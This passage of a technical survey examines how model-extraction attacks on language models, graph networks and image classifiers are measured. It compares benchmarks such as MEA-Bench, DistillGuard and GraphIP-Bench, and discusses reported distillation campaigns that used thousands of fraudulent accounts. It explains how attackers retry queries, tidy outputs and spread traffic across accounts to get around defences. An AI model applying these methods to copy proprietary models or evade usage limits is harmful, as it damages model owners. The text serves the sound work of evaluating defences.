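Unrelated English texts also get high scores on this scale, so testers usually subtract a baseline, b, the average score of unrelated pairs:

rescaled score = (F1 − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.80 and two answers score 0.87, the rescaled score is (0.87 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.35. Identical answers score 1, unrelated answers score about 0, and answers less alike than unrelated ones usually are get a negative score.

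A high BERTScore doesn't guarantee that two answers agree. "The bank should approve this loan" and "The bank should not approve this loan" share nearly all their words and would score well. Conversely, a surrogate that answers only "42" would score badly against a target that writes out a full solution ending in 42, although both are right.

Output quality covers faults that the other measures can miss, such as a model getting stuck repeating itself. Rep-4, a simple measure of repetition, is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. The text "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat" contains seven such sequences, but only four different ones, so its score is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43.

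### Six attacks on the same model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses all three kinds of measure to compare attacks under matched conditions. In its benchmark, MEA-Bench, the target is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and it returns only text. Every surrogate starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family.

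The team collected 100,000 prompts, 80% of them from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from 11 public question sets. Four of the attacks take their queries directly from this pool:

- SeqKD trains the surrogate on the target's answers as they stand.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD surrogate and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- LoRD generates pairs of candidate answers with the surrogate and uses the target's answer to guide the choice between them.
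- GAD trains the surrogate against a second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's.

Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates, then keeps only the final answer from each response. QEDKS writes most of its own queries, using templates and follow-up questions.

The team measured capability as the average accuracy on six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, common misconceptions and school mathematics. They measured BERTScore and Rep-4 on 3,000 other prompts. These are the results after 1,000 queries:

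| Attack | Average accuracy | Text similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching has nearly the highest accuracy but the lowest similarity, while QEDKS has the highest similarity and is two points less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because QEDKS trains on complete responses and Model Leeching on bare answers. A surrogate trained on bare answers can solve the same problems as the target without writing like it.

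The averages also obscure large differences between tests. On school mathematics, GAD scored highest of the six attacks, at 86.05%. On general knowledge it scored lowest, at 35.10%, compared with 63.35% for Model Leeching. More than half of the four-word sequences in GAD's open-ended answers were repeats, which would make its surrogate unappealing as a chatbot.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each average has a margin of error of roughly ±0.9 points from the limited number of test questions alone, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In a separate experiment on defences, using the same two models and 1,000 queries, SeqKD scored 58.29% accuracy and 0.374 similarity with no defence in place. These scores differ from those in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 2.8-point difference in accuracy is larger than the gap between SeqKD and QEDKS.

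### More queries, worse copies

Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
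| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Only SODA became steadily more accurate with more queries, and it gained just 0.58 points from a hundredfold increase. Model Leeching lost more than five points. The similarity scores of SeqKD and SODA fell by more than half at 10,000 queries, and repetition rose from about 0.12 to 0.46 for SeqKD and 0.41 for SODA.

SeqKD's accuracy hardly changed even as its answers became so repetitive, partly because only the mathematics test, one of six, uses text that the surrogate writes. In the other five, the tester takes the listed option to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability as its answer. An owner who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the copy had become much worse at writing.

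An attacker with 10,000 answers can train on 100 of them and discard the rest, so these falling curves don't mean that extra queries protect a model. The team did not tune the main training settings for each budget and always kept the final version of the surrogate, whereas a real attacker would notice the repetition and train differently or stop sooner. An owner plotting an extraction curve should therefore show, for each budget, the best score reached at that budget or any smaller one.

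### The missing starting point

None of these scores shows how much the surrogate learned from the target, because Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy or similarity of the 8-billion-parameter model before extraction. They don't report the target's accuracy either, so a reader can't tell how much there was to learn.

The results after 100 queries are the best available substitute for the starting model's scores. SeqKD updates the surrogate's weights once for every 32 answers, so 100 answers produce only three or four small updates. The surrogate can hardly have changed by then, but it already scored 60.70% and 0.343, almost the same as after 1,000 queries. The starting model probably had similar scores, since both models come from the same developer and had already learned to follow instructions. If so, most of QEDKS's similarity of 0.349 existed before the attack, and Model Leeching's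 training on bare answers removed it, leaving a similarity of 0.073.

The mix of queries may explain why accuracy rose so little. School mathematics problems make up 2% of the pool, or about 20 of the first 1,000 prompts, whereas an attacker who wanted to copy the target's mathematical ability would send mathematics problems. The training sets for five of the six tests together supply only about 88 of the 1,000 prompts, and the sixth test has none.

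MEA-Bench does include one comparison with a starting model, for a different pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogates started as Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The team was testing whether 508 multiple-choice questions could identify copies, and so recorded how often each model chose the same option as the target:

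| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.8% |
| After SeqKD | 25.2% |
| After SODA | 25.4% |
| After QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not trained by the attacker | 70.5% |

QEDKS raised agreement by almost 19 points, while the other two attacks slightly lowered it. But the instruction-following version of the same small model, which anyone could download, agreed with the target far more often than any of the surrogates. An attacker would therefore have done better on this measure by starting with that version than by sending 1,000 queries.

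A test for language models needs reference scores for at least three models: the starting model, the target, and the same starting model trained on answers from another source. The third is equivalent to the independent-label baseline for classifiers. Part of this control would be easy to add to MEA-Bench, because many of the public question sets in its pool originally came with answers, which the team removed.

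### DistillGuard's effectiveness ratio

Developers can try to make a language model's answers less useful for training without making them much less useful to customers. To test such defences, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, used a ratio:

effectiveness ratio = surrogate's score with the defence / surrogate's score without it

A ratio of 1 means that the defence had no effect, and a lower ratio is supposed to mean better protection. The target was Qwen3-14B, the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the attacker sent 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on other tasks. Jiang tried nine versions of three kinds of defence. The service could paraphrase its answers, replace some of them with plausible wrong ones, or return less text. Here are the strongest version of each of the first two and two ways of returning less:

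| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) | Ratios, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 1.024, 0.986, 1.026 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.982, 1.026, 0.930 |
| No more than 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.950, 1.020, 0.988 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.463, 1.026, 0.944 |

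Nine defences, each measured on three tests, give 27 ratios, and 26 of them lie between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception is the mathematics result for the defence that removes the reasoning and returns only the final answer. Jiang concludes that most defences of this type hardly hinder copying.

Many of the differences could be due to chance. The programming test has 164 problems, so the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% means the surrogate solved four more. The mathematics test has 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about four points. Jiang suggests that wrong answers may have improved the programming score by reducing overfitting, but a gain of four problems is too small to support an explanation.

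Jiang also measured the harm to customers, as the proportion of the target's own score that a defence removes. Removing the reasoning reduced the target's accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is strange, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer. The procedure may have deleted many of the answers as well, or left them in a form that the grading program couldn't read. If the surrogate trained on the same damaged text, its poor score would not show what happens when a service returns correct answers without reasoning.

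### Gain over the starting model

The effectiveness ratio has a more general weakness, which an invented example shows. A surrogate scores 60 on a test before the attack. Training on the target's ordinary answers raises its score to 68, and training on defended answers raises it to 62. The effectiveness ratio is 62/68, or 0.91, which looks like a failed defence. But the attacker gained eight points without the defence and only two with it, so the defence blocked 75% of the gain:

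share of gain blocked = (undefended − defended) / (undefended − starting score)

A perfect defence would have left the surrogate at 60, for a ratio of 0.88. The ratio could fall further only if the defended answers made the surrogate worse than when it started, and an attacker who noticed that would go back to the starting model. The lowest useful ratio therefore depends on how good the surrogate was at the start, which makes ratios from different tests hard to compare.

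Jiang's main results don't include the surrogate's starting scores, so a reader can't calculate the share of gain blocked. The limit of 512 tokens reduced the mathematics score from 67.8% to 64.4%. This blocked 12% of the gain if the surrogate started at 40%, but 44% if it started at 60%. If it started above 67.8%, training on undefended answers had lowered its score, so there was no gain to block.

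Jiang says that the surrogate trained without reasoning, which scored 31.4%, was substantially worse than the starting model. The ratio of 0.463 therefore exaggerates the protection, because a sensible attacker would discard that surrogate and keep the starting model. The effective ratio is the starting model's score divided by 67.8%, and it is higher than 0.463 by an unknown amount.

The share of gain blocked can mislead when the gain is small. If the undefended surrogate gains only one point, from 60 to 61, a defended score of 60.5 means that the defence blocked half of the gain, but a half-point difference could easily be chance. A tester should therefore publish all three scores as well as the percentage. Adding the target's score shows how much of the gap between the surrogate and the target the attacker closed. If the surrogate starts at 60 and the target scores 80, an attacker who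 reaches 68 without the defence and 62 with it has closed 40% and 10% of the gap, respectively.

### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

DistillGuard's attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of distillation defences make the same assumption without stating it. They propose describing every attacker by a query budget (Q), a data budget (D) that counts distinct prompts, and an interface profile (P). The profile describes what customers can send, how the service processes the model's output, and what it returns.

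If Q is larger than D, the attacker can send the same prompt several times and keep the best response. If Q is smaller, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send. The developer can limit Q through the price and number of calls, but D depends on how many good prompts the attacker can write or find. A figure such as "10,000 queries" could describe 10,000 prompts sent once each or 1,000 prompts sent ten times each, and a defence might work against one and fail against the other.

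Some attacks generate most of their queries from a few starting prompts. In MEA-Bench, QEDKS had a budget of 1,000 queries, but the attacker needed to supply only three questions. The attack generated the rest from these, 498 using templates and 499 as follow-ups. A tester should therefore report both the prompts an attacker starts with and those the attack generates.

The interface profile extends the output interface to include what happens before the service returns its answer. For example, some developers show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Several developers have also stopped returning token probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues had used to recover the last layers of commercial models.

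Libon and colleagues applied their scheme to antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes how the target picks each token, favouring tokens that should worsen a surrogate trained on them. The original tests had suggested that the defence could reduce the surrogate's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the target's by 20%. The team used the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, and changed the assumed attacker one step at a time.

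They first kept the original budgets, averaging one query per problem, but let the attacker tidy up the collected text before training, which needs no extra queries. In the original tests, stronger versions of the defence had pushed the surrogate's accuracy below that of the starting model. With tidied text, the surrogate was more accurate than the starting model at every defence strength that left the target at least 70% accurate.

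They then allowed the attacker up to four times as many queries as it had problems, so that it could retry problems the target had got wrong. At the three weakest of the five defence strengths tested, twice as many queries as problems almost cancelled the defence's effect.

Finally, they tested an interface that gives customers an additional way to influence how the model answers. Some commercial services offer this feature, though at least one developer has removed it from newer models. With it, the surrogate's accuracy rose by about another five points at every query budget, and at the larger budgets the defence had almost no effect at any of the five strengths. A developer who adopted the defence on the basis of the original tests could therefore get very little of the expected protection on a service that offers this feature.

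MEA-Bench shows that the measured effect of this defence also depends on the attack, even when the interface and query budget stay the same. With 1,000 queries to the Qwen target, the defence lowered the accuracy of QEDKS's surrogate from 63.34% to 59.83%, but the accuracy of SODA's surrogate rose slightly, from 57.68% to 58.26%.

No value of Q is an obvious choice for a tester. Libon and colleagues suggest basing it on ordinary customers, who also have to retry when a defence makes the answers worse. Suppose a defended model answers half of the problems correctly every time and the other half 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. A customer who wants a correct answer to every problem needs one attempt for each easier problem and an average of 2.5 for each harder one, or 1.75 overall. For 5,231 problems, that is about 9,150 queries. A stronger defence causes more retries, so the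 tester must assume an attacker with more queries. In the experiments, attackers with budgets set this way recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the stronger settings.

This method, and the retries in general, assume that the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. That is easy for mathematics problems with published solutions but much harder for essays or legal advice. The scheme also treats the attacker's computing as free. This is a reasonable precaution for the three-billion-parameter surrogate in the experiments, but some attackers couldn't afford to train a very large one.

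The experiments test one defence on one set of problems, with one surrogate and a fixed data budget. They don't show how well other defences would work, but one counterexample is enough to show that a claim such as "this defence reduces copying by 40%" is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's budgets and interface.

### Test budgets and reported campaigns

In February 2026, three American developers said that others were copying their language models on a large scale. Their statements are the best available indication of real query budgets, but all the figures are the companies' own claims.

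Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign by an unnamed party to make Google's model Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The last column compares the size of each campaign with the 10,000 queries in MEA-Bench's largest test.

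| Source of the claim | Alleged copier | Claimed volume | Multiple of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | 15 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 340 |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | 1,300 |
| Google | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | 10 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Libon and colleagues, citing the memo, add that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of sending queries through third parties to hide where they came from.

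The tests in this section all used far smaller budgets than the largest of these campaigns. DistillGuard used 10,000 queries, and the largest budget in Libon and colleagues' experiments was about 21,000. Extending MEA-Bench's curves to 13 million queries would be unreliable because most were flat or falling by 10,000. MEA-Bench also used surrogates with eight billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. A company building a commercial model can train all the weights of a much larger model.

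Exchanges also have no standard length. MEA-Bench limits each answer to 1,536 tokens, but an exchange with a model that is writing software can be much longer. The companies also don't say how many of the prompts were distinct, so their figures give the query budgets but not the data budgets. Anthropic says it saw variations of similar prompts tens of thousands of times.

The tests don't cover some of the reported uses. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. It also says that copiers used Claude to generate new training tasks. In both cases, the surrogate might learn a lot without imitating Claude's answers, and a text-similarity score could miss that learning.

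The campaigns focused on valuable skills. Anthropic lists reasoning, programming and use of software tools, while Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. MEA-Bench's prompts are mostly general conversation, and none of its six accuracy tests covers programming or tool use. An owner worried about this kind of copying should test the skills a competitor would want, using prompts chosen for those skills.

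The attributions warrant some caution. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported. Neither Anthropic nor Google reports how much any copier's model improved, so the campaigns' query counts can't be placed on an extraction curve.

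If Anthropic's figures are right, the limit on each account is a poor guide to an attacker's query budget. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. A developer choosing a query budget for a pre-release test should therefore estimate how many accounts an attacker could open and multiply that by the limit per account.

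## Shared test protocols and what they still lack

To judge whether 85% fidelity is high for a particular kind of model, an owner needs results from other models measured in the same way, and few exist. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine-learning models and reviewed the 47 about image classifiers, the only group large enough to support general conclusions about testing. No measure appears in all 47 papers. Task accuracy is the most common, and many papers leave out fidelity.

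To find out which results could fairly be compared, the team sorted the papers by what the attacker knows: the kind of data (original, related, unrelated or none), whether the surrogate's architecture matches the target's, and the kind of output (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients). The most common of the 24 combinations, in which the attacker has unrelated images, a different architecture and only labels, contains at most 11 papers. More than half of the combinations contain three or fewer, and a quarter contain none. No paper tests an attacker who receives explanations and has related or unrelated images.

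Even two papers in the same group may not be comparable, because the scheme leaves out whether models started from pretrained weights. The team had to omit this because only 7 of the 47 papers report it for the target and 18 for the surrogate. The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* suggest that such an unreported choice could affect results more than the difference between two attacks.

Researchers also disagree about how to define the categories. Suppose an owner trains a classifier on half of an image dataset and the attacker uses the other half. Some researchers would call the attacker's images original data because they come from the same distribution, while others reserve that term for the images the owner trained on. Some also call an attack data-free even if it uses real photographs to train an image generator, as long as the surrogate learns only from generated images.

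The results that can be compared cover a narrow range of tasks. Of the 47 papers, 45 test attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs, and only eight use the harder CIFAR-100. None tests an attack on a vision transformer, a newer design that was among the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at the time of the review. The owner of a model that reads high-resolution medical scans would find no results for a similar model.

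### From missing numbers to mismatched attackers

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber had already complained about "the lack of a uniform reporting standard" in their 2023 survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. They wrote that papers measured success in different ways and that many omitted the figures needed to judge how efficient an attack was. In the survey's table of attacks that train a surrogate, the number of queries per parameter is missing for more than half the entries. Most of the remaining figures rely on the survey team's estimates of the target's size.

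The survey's remedy was to report more metrics. One was relative accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's. For example, an attack called Knockoff Nets produced a surrogate that was 76.2% accurate from a target that was 78.8% accurate, a relative accuracy of 97%. The surrogate's accuracy alone would understate the attack's success. The survey also recommended reporting fidelity, transferability and queries per parameter.

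By 2025 the diagnosis had changed. Oliynyk and colleagues now argued that complete numbers are not enough, because two attacks can be compared only if the attackers know the same things. They knew of no established best practices for testing extraction attacks, so they proposed their own:

- Before an experiment, researchers should state the threat model and check whether the attacker's data overlap with the target's training or test data. To compare a new attack with an old one, they should attack the same target or train one to about the same accuracy.
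- During the experiment, they should report both accuracy and fidelity, leave any standard test set unchanged, and use earlier attacks with the same threat model as baselines. They should also test each part of a new attack separately to see how much it contributes.
- Afterwards, they should try the attack on real services and against defences, and publish the code and any negative results.

This advice would make papers easier to compare, but it doesn't specify which targets, attackers or budgets to use, so two teams could follow all of it and still have none of these in common. It is also written for people who invent attacks. A model owner needs a control surrogate trained on independent labels and enough repeated runs to show how much the scores vary, and the advice asks for neither.

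Test protocols are further developed in research on adversarial examples than in research on model extraction. Researchers who study adversarial examples have a shared benchmark, RobustBench, and expect a new defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around that particular defence. Oliynyk and colleagues call for similar guidelines for defences against extraction.

### GraphIP-Bench

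The most extensive shared protocol of this kind so far is for graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, or graph. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node and each citation is a link, and the model might predict a paper's subject from its words and the papers it is linked to. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 attacks and 12 defences on ten graphs with three model architectures.

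The protocol fixes many choices that research teams otherwise make for themselves. Every graph has separate sets of nodes for training the target, tuning it, querying it and testing the surrogate. All attacks use the same query set, and most results are averages of three runs. The protocol sets five query budgets, from 5% to 100% of the test set's size. The attacker may have the nodes' features, the links between nodes, both or neither.

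To check their versions of the attacks, Zhao and colleagues compared their results with the closest ones in the original papers. On Cora, a citation network, one attack scored 94.8% fidelity, compared with 80.9% originally, and another scored 68.2%, compared with about 80%. The largest difference was 16.5 points. The budgets and data splits differed, so neither set of results is necessarily wrong. Still, a fidelity score can change by more than ten points when someone else tests what is supposed to be the same attack.

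The table gives the fidelity of five attacks, averaged over seven of the graphs and all five budgets.

| Attack | Features and links | Features only | Links only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFEA-III | 89.77% | 89.65% | 89.68% | 89.69% |
| MEA5 | 83.92% | 84.31% | 84.03% | 20.19% |
| CEGA | 83.08% | 82.68% | 83.80% | 82.08% |
| AdvMEA | 63.77% | 64.21% | 63.49% | 64.37% |
| MEA1 | 60.33% | 60.34% | 60.32% | 18.98% |

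Withholding either the features or the links made almost no difference. Withholding both severely weakened MEA5 but had no effect on DFEA-III, which generates its own queries. An owner who had tested only MEA5 might conclude that a model is safe as long as nobody else has the graph.

With medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. It is unclear how much of this came from copying, because the benchmark evaluates attacks by accuracy, fidelity and F1 (a version of accuracy that gives more weight to rare classes), with no independent-label baseline. The scores are more informative on OGBN-Arxiv, which has 40 classes. The targets there were only 38% to 55% accurate, yet the strongest attacks reached about 75% to 82% fidelity. If a target is 38% accurate and a surrogate agrees with it 80% of the time, the surrogate must reproduce at least 42 of every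 62 mistakes. Two networks of the same simple design might share some mistakes even without copying, so a control would still be useful.

Three runs are also too few for some attacks. On Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, an attack called Realistic had a mean fidelity of 67.9% at the second-smallest budget, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. Two runs at about 94% and one at about 15% would give those figures. An attacker who got the bad run could detect it by checking the copy against some held-back answers and then train again, so the mean would understate the danger.

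The benchmark's measure of sample efficiency is also flawed, because it is the budget at which an attack reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. An attack that never exceeds 20% fidelity but reaches 18% at the smallest budget would count as highly efficient. A model's owner needs to know how many queries an attack takes to reach a fixed fidelity. The benchmark's extraction curves show the budget required, but the owner would have to convert it into a number of queries, because budgets are percentages of the test set, whose size differs between graphs.

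### When the surrogate reverses the ranking

Zhao and colleagues varied the architectures of the target and the surrogate independently on four graphs. These are the fidelity scores for one attack at the 25% budget on RomanEmpire, a graph made from Wikipedia text:

| Target | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.1% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| GAT | 53.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
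| GraphSAGE | 38.5% | 47.9% | 92.3% |

The GraphSAGE target is the hardest to copy with a GCN surrogate and the easiest with a GraphSAGE surrogate. A tester who used only GCN surrogates, the benchmark's default, would recommend GraphSAGE, the model most exposed to an attacker who tries all three surrogate types.

This also weakens one of the benchmark's main findings, that heterophilic graphs, in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, are systematically harder to copy. Only 29% of the links in RomanEmpire join nodes of the same class, compared with 93% in a graph of physics co-authors. In the main tests, which used GCN models, the best attacks that rely on real data reached 77% on RomanEmpire at the 25% budget, but the table shows 92.3% on the same graph with GraphSAGE models. On AmazonRatings, the benchmark's other heterophilic graph, the strongest attacks reached at least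 93% even in the main tests. Two graphs are too few to establish a general rule, and the results on these two conflict.

### Defences that defeat only some attacks

Seven of the defences change the target's answers or look for suspicious queries. Rounding the probabilities to two bits, which leaves only four possible values, seemed the most effective against copying in the tests on other tasks. These tasks included link prediction, where the model predicts whether two nodes are connected. Rounding reduced the fidelity of an attack called MEA2 from 95.6% to 28.9%, and four other attacks also fell to 28.9%.

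A score of 28.9% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing. It equals the share of test pairs that are connected, so the surrogates probably predicted a connection for every pair. An attacker could reverse every prediction and get 71.1% without learning anything about the target. The drop therefore shows that those attacks failed to cope with rounded probabilities, but it is only weak evidence of how much information the rounded probabilities still contained. CEGA fell only from 92.1% to 87.8%.

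This result depends heavily on the choice of summary. Across the 11 attacks tested on link prediction, rounding lowered the median fidelity by 26 points, from 94.4% to 68.8%, but lowered the highest fidelity by only 10 points, from 97.9% to 87.8%. Zhao and colleagues use the median to summarise their tests of watermarks, but an attacker can choose the best attack, so the highest score is a better guide for a model's owner.

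In another test, on RomanEmpire, returning only the label instead of probabilities raised the fidelity of a GCN surrogate from 63.1% to 71.6%. An attacker can ignore the probabilities and use only the label, so the lower score shows only that this attack made poor use of them. The benchmark leaves adaptive, multi-step attacks to future work, so its defence scores measure resistance to a fixed set of attacks.

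The other five defences are meant to help an owner prove theft afterwards. Four are watermarks, which train the model to give particular answers to secret inputs that the owner can later send to a suspected copy. On the Computers graph, all four watermarks were detectable in 100% of checks on the protected model. On the surrogates, the rates were 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0%, although the surrogates' median fidelity to the protected models ranged from 71% to 85%. Earlier tests had often checked only the protected model. Testing the surrogate as well is the benchmark's most useful innovation, because it shows whether a watermark carries over to a copy, which fidelity can't measure.

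### What the existing protocols compare

The table compares GraphIP-Bench with four other protocols described earlier. *SecurityNet* tested public image classifiers, and Libon and colleagues re-examined one defence for language models.

| Protocol | Models | What the attacker receives | Query budgets | Main measures | Attackers | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphIP-Bench | Graph neural networks | Labels or probabilities | 5% to 100% of the test set's size | Accuracy, fidelity, watermark detection | 12 fixed attacks | Attacks and defences, with a small comparison of architectures |
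| MEA-Bench | Language models | Text | 100 to 10,000 | Accuracy, text similarity, repetition | 6 fixed attacks | Attacks and defences |
| DistillGuard | Language models | Text | 10,000 | Accuracy and conversation quality | 1 fixed attack | Defences |
| *SecurityNet* | Image classifiers | Probabilities | Half of the training set | Mainly task accuracy | 1 main attack | 389 targets |
| Libon and colleagues | Language models | Text, with variations in what customers can control | 1 to 4 per problem | Accuracy in mathematics | 1 attacker, strengthened in steps | Assumptions about the attacker |

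Only *SecurityNet* compares many targets, but it relies mainly on one fairly weak attack, and its budget depends on the size of each dataset. GraphIP-Bench has the widest range of attacks but mostly uses a single attack when it varies the target's architecture. An owner choosing between two models would need tests of many models for the same task, with several attackers using the same budgets. Testing predictors on unseen families, as described earlier, requires the same kind of data.

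No one has built such a benchmark for language models, for practical reasons. Each combination of target, attack, budget, interface and repeated run needs its own surrogate, so ten targets, six attacks, five budgets, three interfaces and five runs would require 4,500. That is manageable on small graphs, where most attacks in GraphIP-Bench take only a few minutes, but not with large language models. The benchmark would have to test fewer combinations, for example by first using small surrogates to find the strongest attacks.

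Any fixed benchmark also becomes easier to beat over time. A newer attack may need far fewer queries, as the attacks on kernel support vector machines showed. Testers should therefore report each score with the version of the attack set that produced it. When they add a stronger attack, they need to run it on the older models before comparing them with newer ones.

### One score or a profile

A single extraction score would let a buyer compare two suppliers, a developer see whether each new version is easier to copy than the last, and a regulator set a limit. If the score were compulsory, owners would also find it harder to publish only their most flattering results.

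The difficulty is deciding how to calculate it, because the choice can change which target looks safest. On RomanEmpire, averaging the scores of the three surrogates makes the GraphSAGE target look safest, at 59.6%, compared with 73.4% for GCN and 69.6% for GAT. Taking the highest score for each target instead makes GraphSAGE look most exposed, at 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for GCN and 78.3% for GAT.

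Here the highest of the three surrogates' scores is a better choice than their average. An attacker who has recorded the target's answers can train all three surrogates on them without sending another query, then keep the one that best predicts held-back answers. Averaging would make sense only if the attacker had to pick an architecture at random and couldn't try another.

The ranking can also change with the query budget, the attacker's goal and, for language models, whether the test measures accuracy or style. These differences can't be resolved in the same way, because any formula that combines the results has to weight each one, and weights that suit a hospital would not suit a spam filter.

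A profile reports the results separately. It might give the highest fidelity at each of three budgets for an attacker with original data and for one with related data. But comparing two profiles often won't produce a clear winner, and an owner can draw attention to whichever row looks best.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the whole profile and agree in advance on one row for quick comparisons. For image classifiers, this row could be the highest fidelity that a named set of attacks reaches with 10,000 queries, related images and public pretrained weights. It would cover only one kind of attacker, but buyers facing a different threat could use the rest of the profile.

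### The minimum report

Readers can compare two results only if they can tell how the tests differed. The table lists what a report would need to include, with an invented example for a bird photo classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | ResNet-50 with ImageNet starting weights, trained on 50,000 private photographs; 91% accurate |
| Interface | Most likely species, with a confidence score to two decimal places; no explanations |
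| Attacker's data | 20,000 public photographs of the same species, none of them in the target's training or test sets |
| Surrogates | ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both with ImageNet starting weights |
| Attacks | Names and code versions, with any changes made to get around the target's defences |
| Queries | 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 calls, a tenth of them for validation; each photograph sent once |
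| Test set | 5,000 of the owner's photographs, with each species as common as in customers' queries |
| Selection | The surrogate with the highest agreement on the validation photographs |
| Results | Fidelity and task accuracy at every budget, for each of five runs |
| Control | The same surrogates trained on labels from a different bird classifier, for each of five runs |

Suppose that with 20,000 queries the five runs score between 84% and 86% fidelity, and the controls score between 78% and 80%. The service's answers then added about six points. If the service returns all the probabilities in a second test that is otherwise the same, and fidelity rises to between 89% and 91%, the extra five points come from the interface. If the second test also uses better photographs, the two effects can't be separated, but readers can at least see this from the report.

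Reporting the selection rule shows whether the tester chose the surrogate without using the test scores, as a real attacker would have to. The test set needs its own entry because researchers sometimes use part of a standard test set as the attacker's data. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that testing on the smaller set that remains makes results hard to compare with earlier work, especially when the scores are close.

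Reports on other kinds of model need extra entries. For a language model, the report should give the surrogate's scores before the attack and the number of distinct prompts. If the service returns explanations, the report should give their length and precision. For a graph neural network, it should list which features and links the attacker can see, because the answer about one node also depends on its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues point out that a query budget alone doesn't describe how much information the attacker has.

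Test results for private models are also hard to compare, because nobody else can rerun the tests. If one company reports 70% fidelity and another reports 85%, the second may just have better attackers. To check, both companies could also run their attacks on the same public reference model. If the first company's attackers reached 75% on that model and the second's reached 90%, most of the gap between the original results would probably be due to the attackers. This is similar to Oliynyk and colleagues' advice to attack the same target as earlier work, but no owner has to share its model.

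A full report could also help an attacker, since it includes the attack that worked best and the data that attack used. The model's owner could give the full report to an outside auditor and publish only the agreed row, the control score and the version of the attack set.
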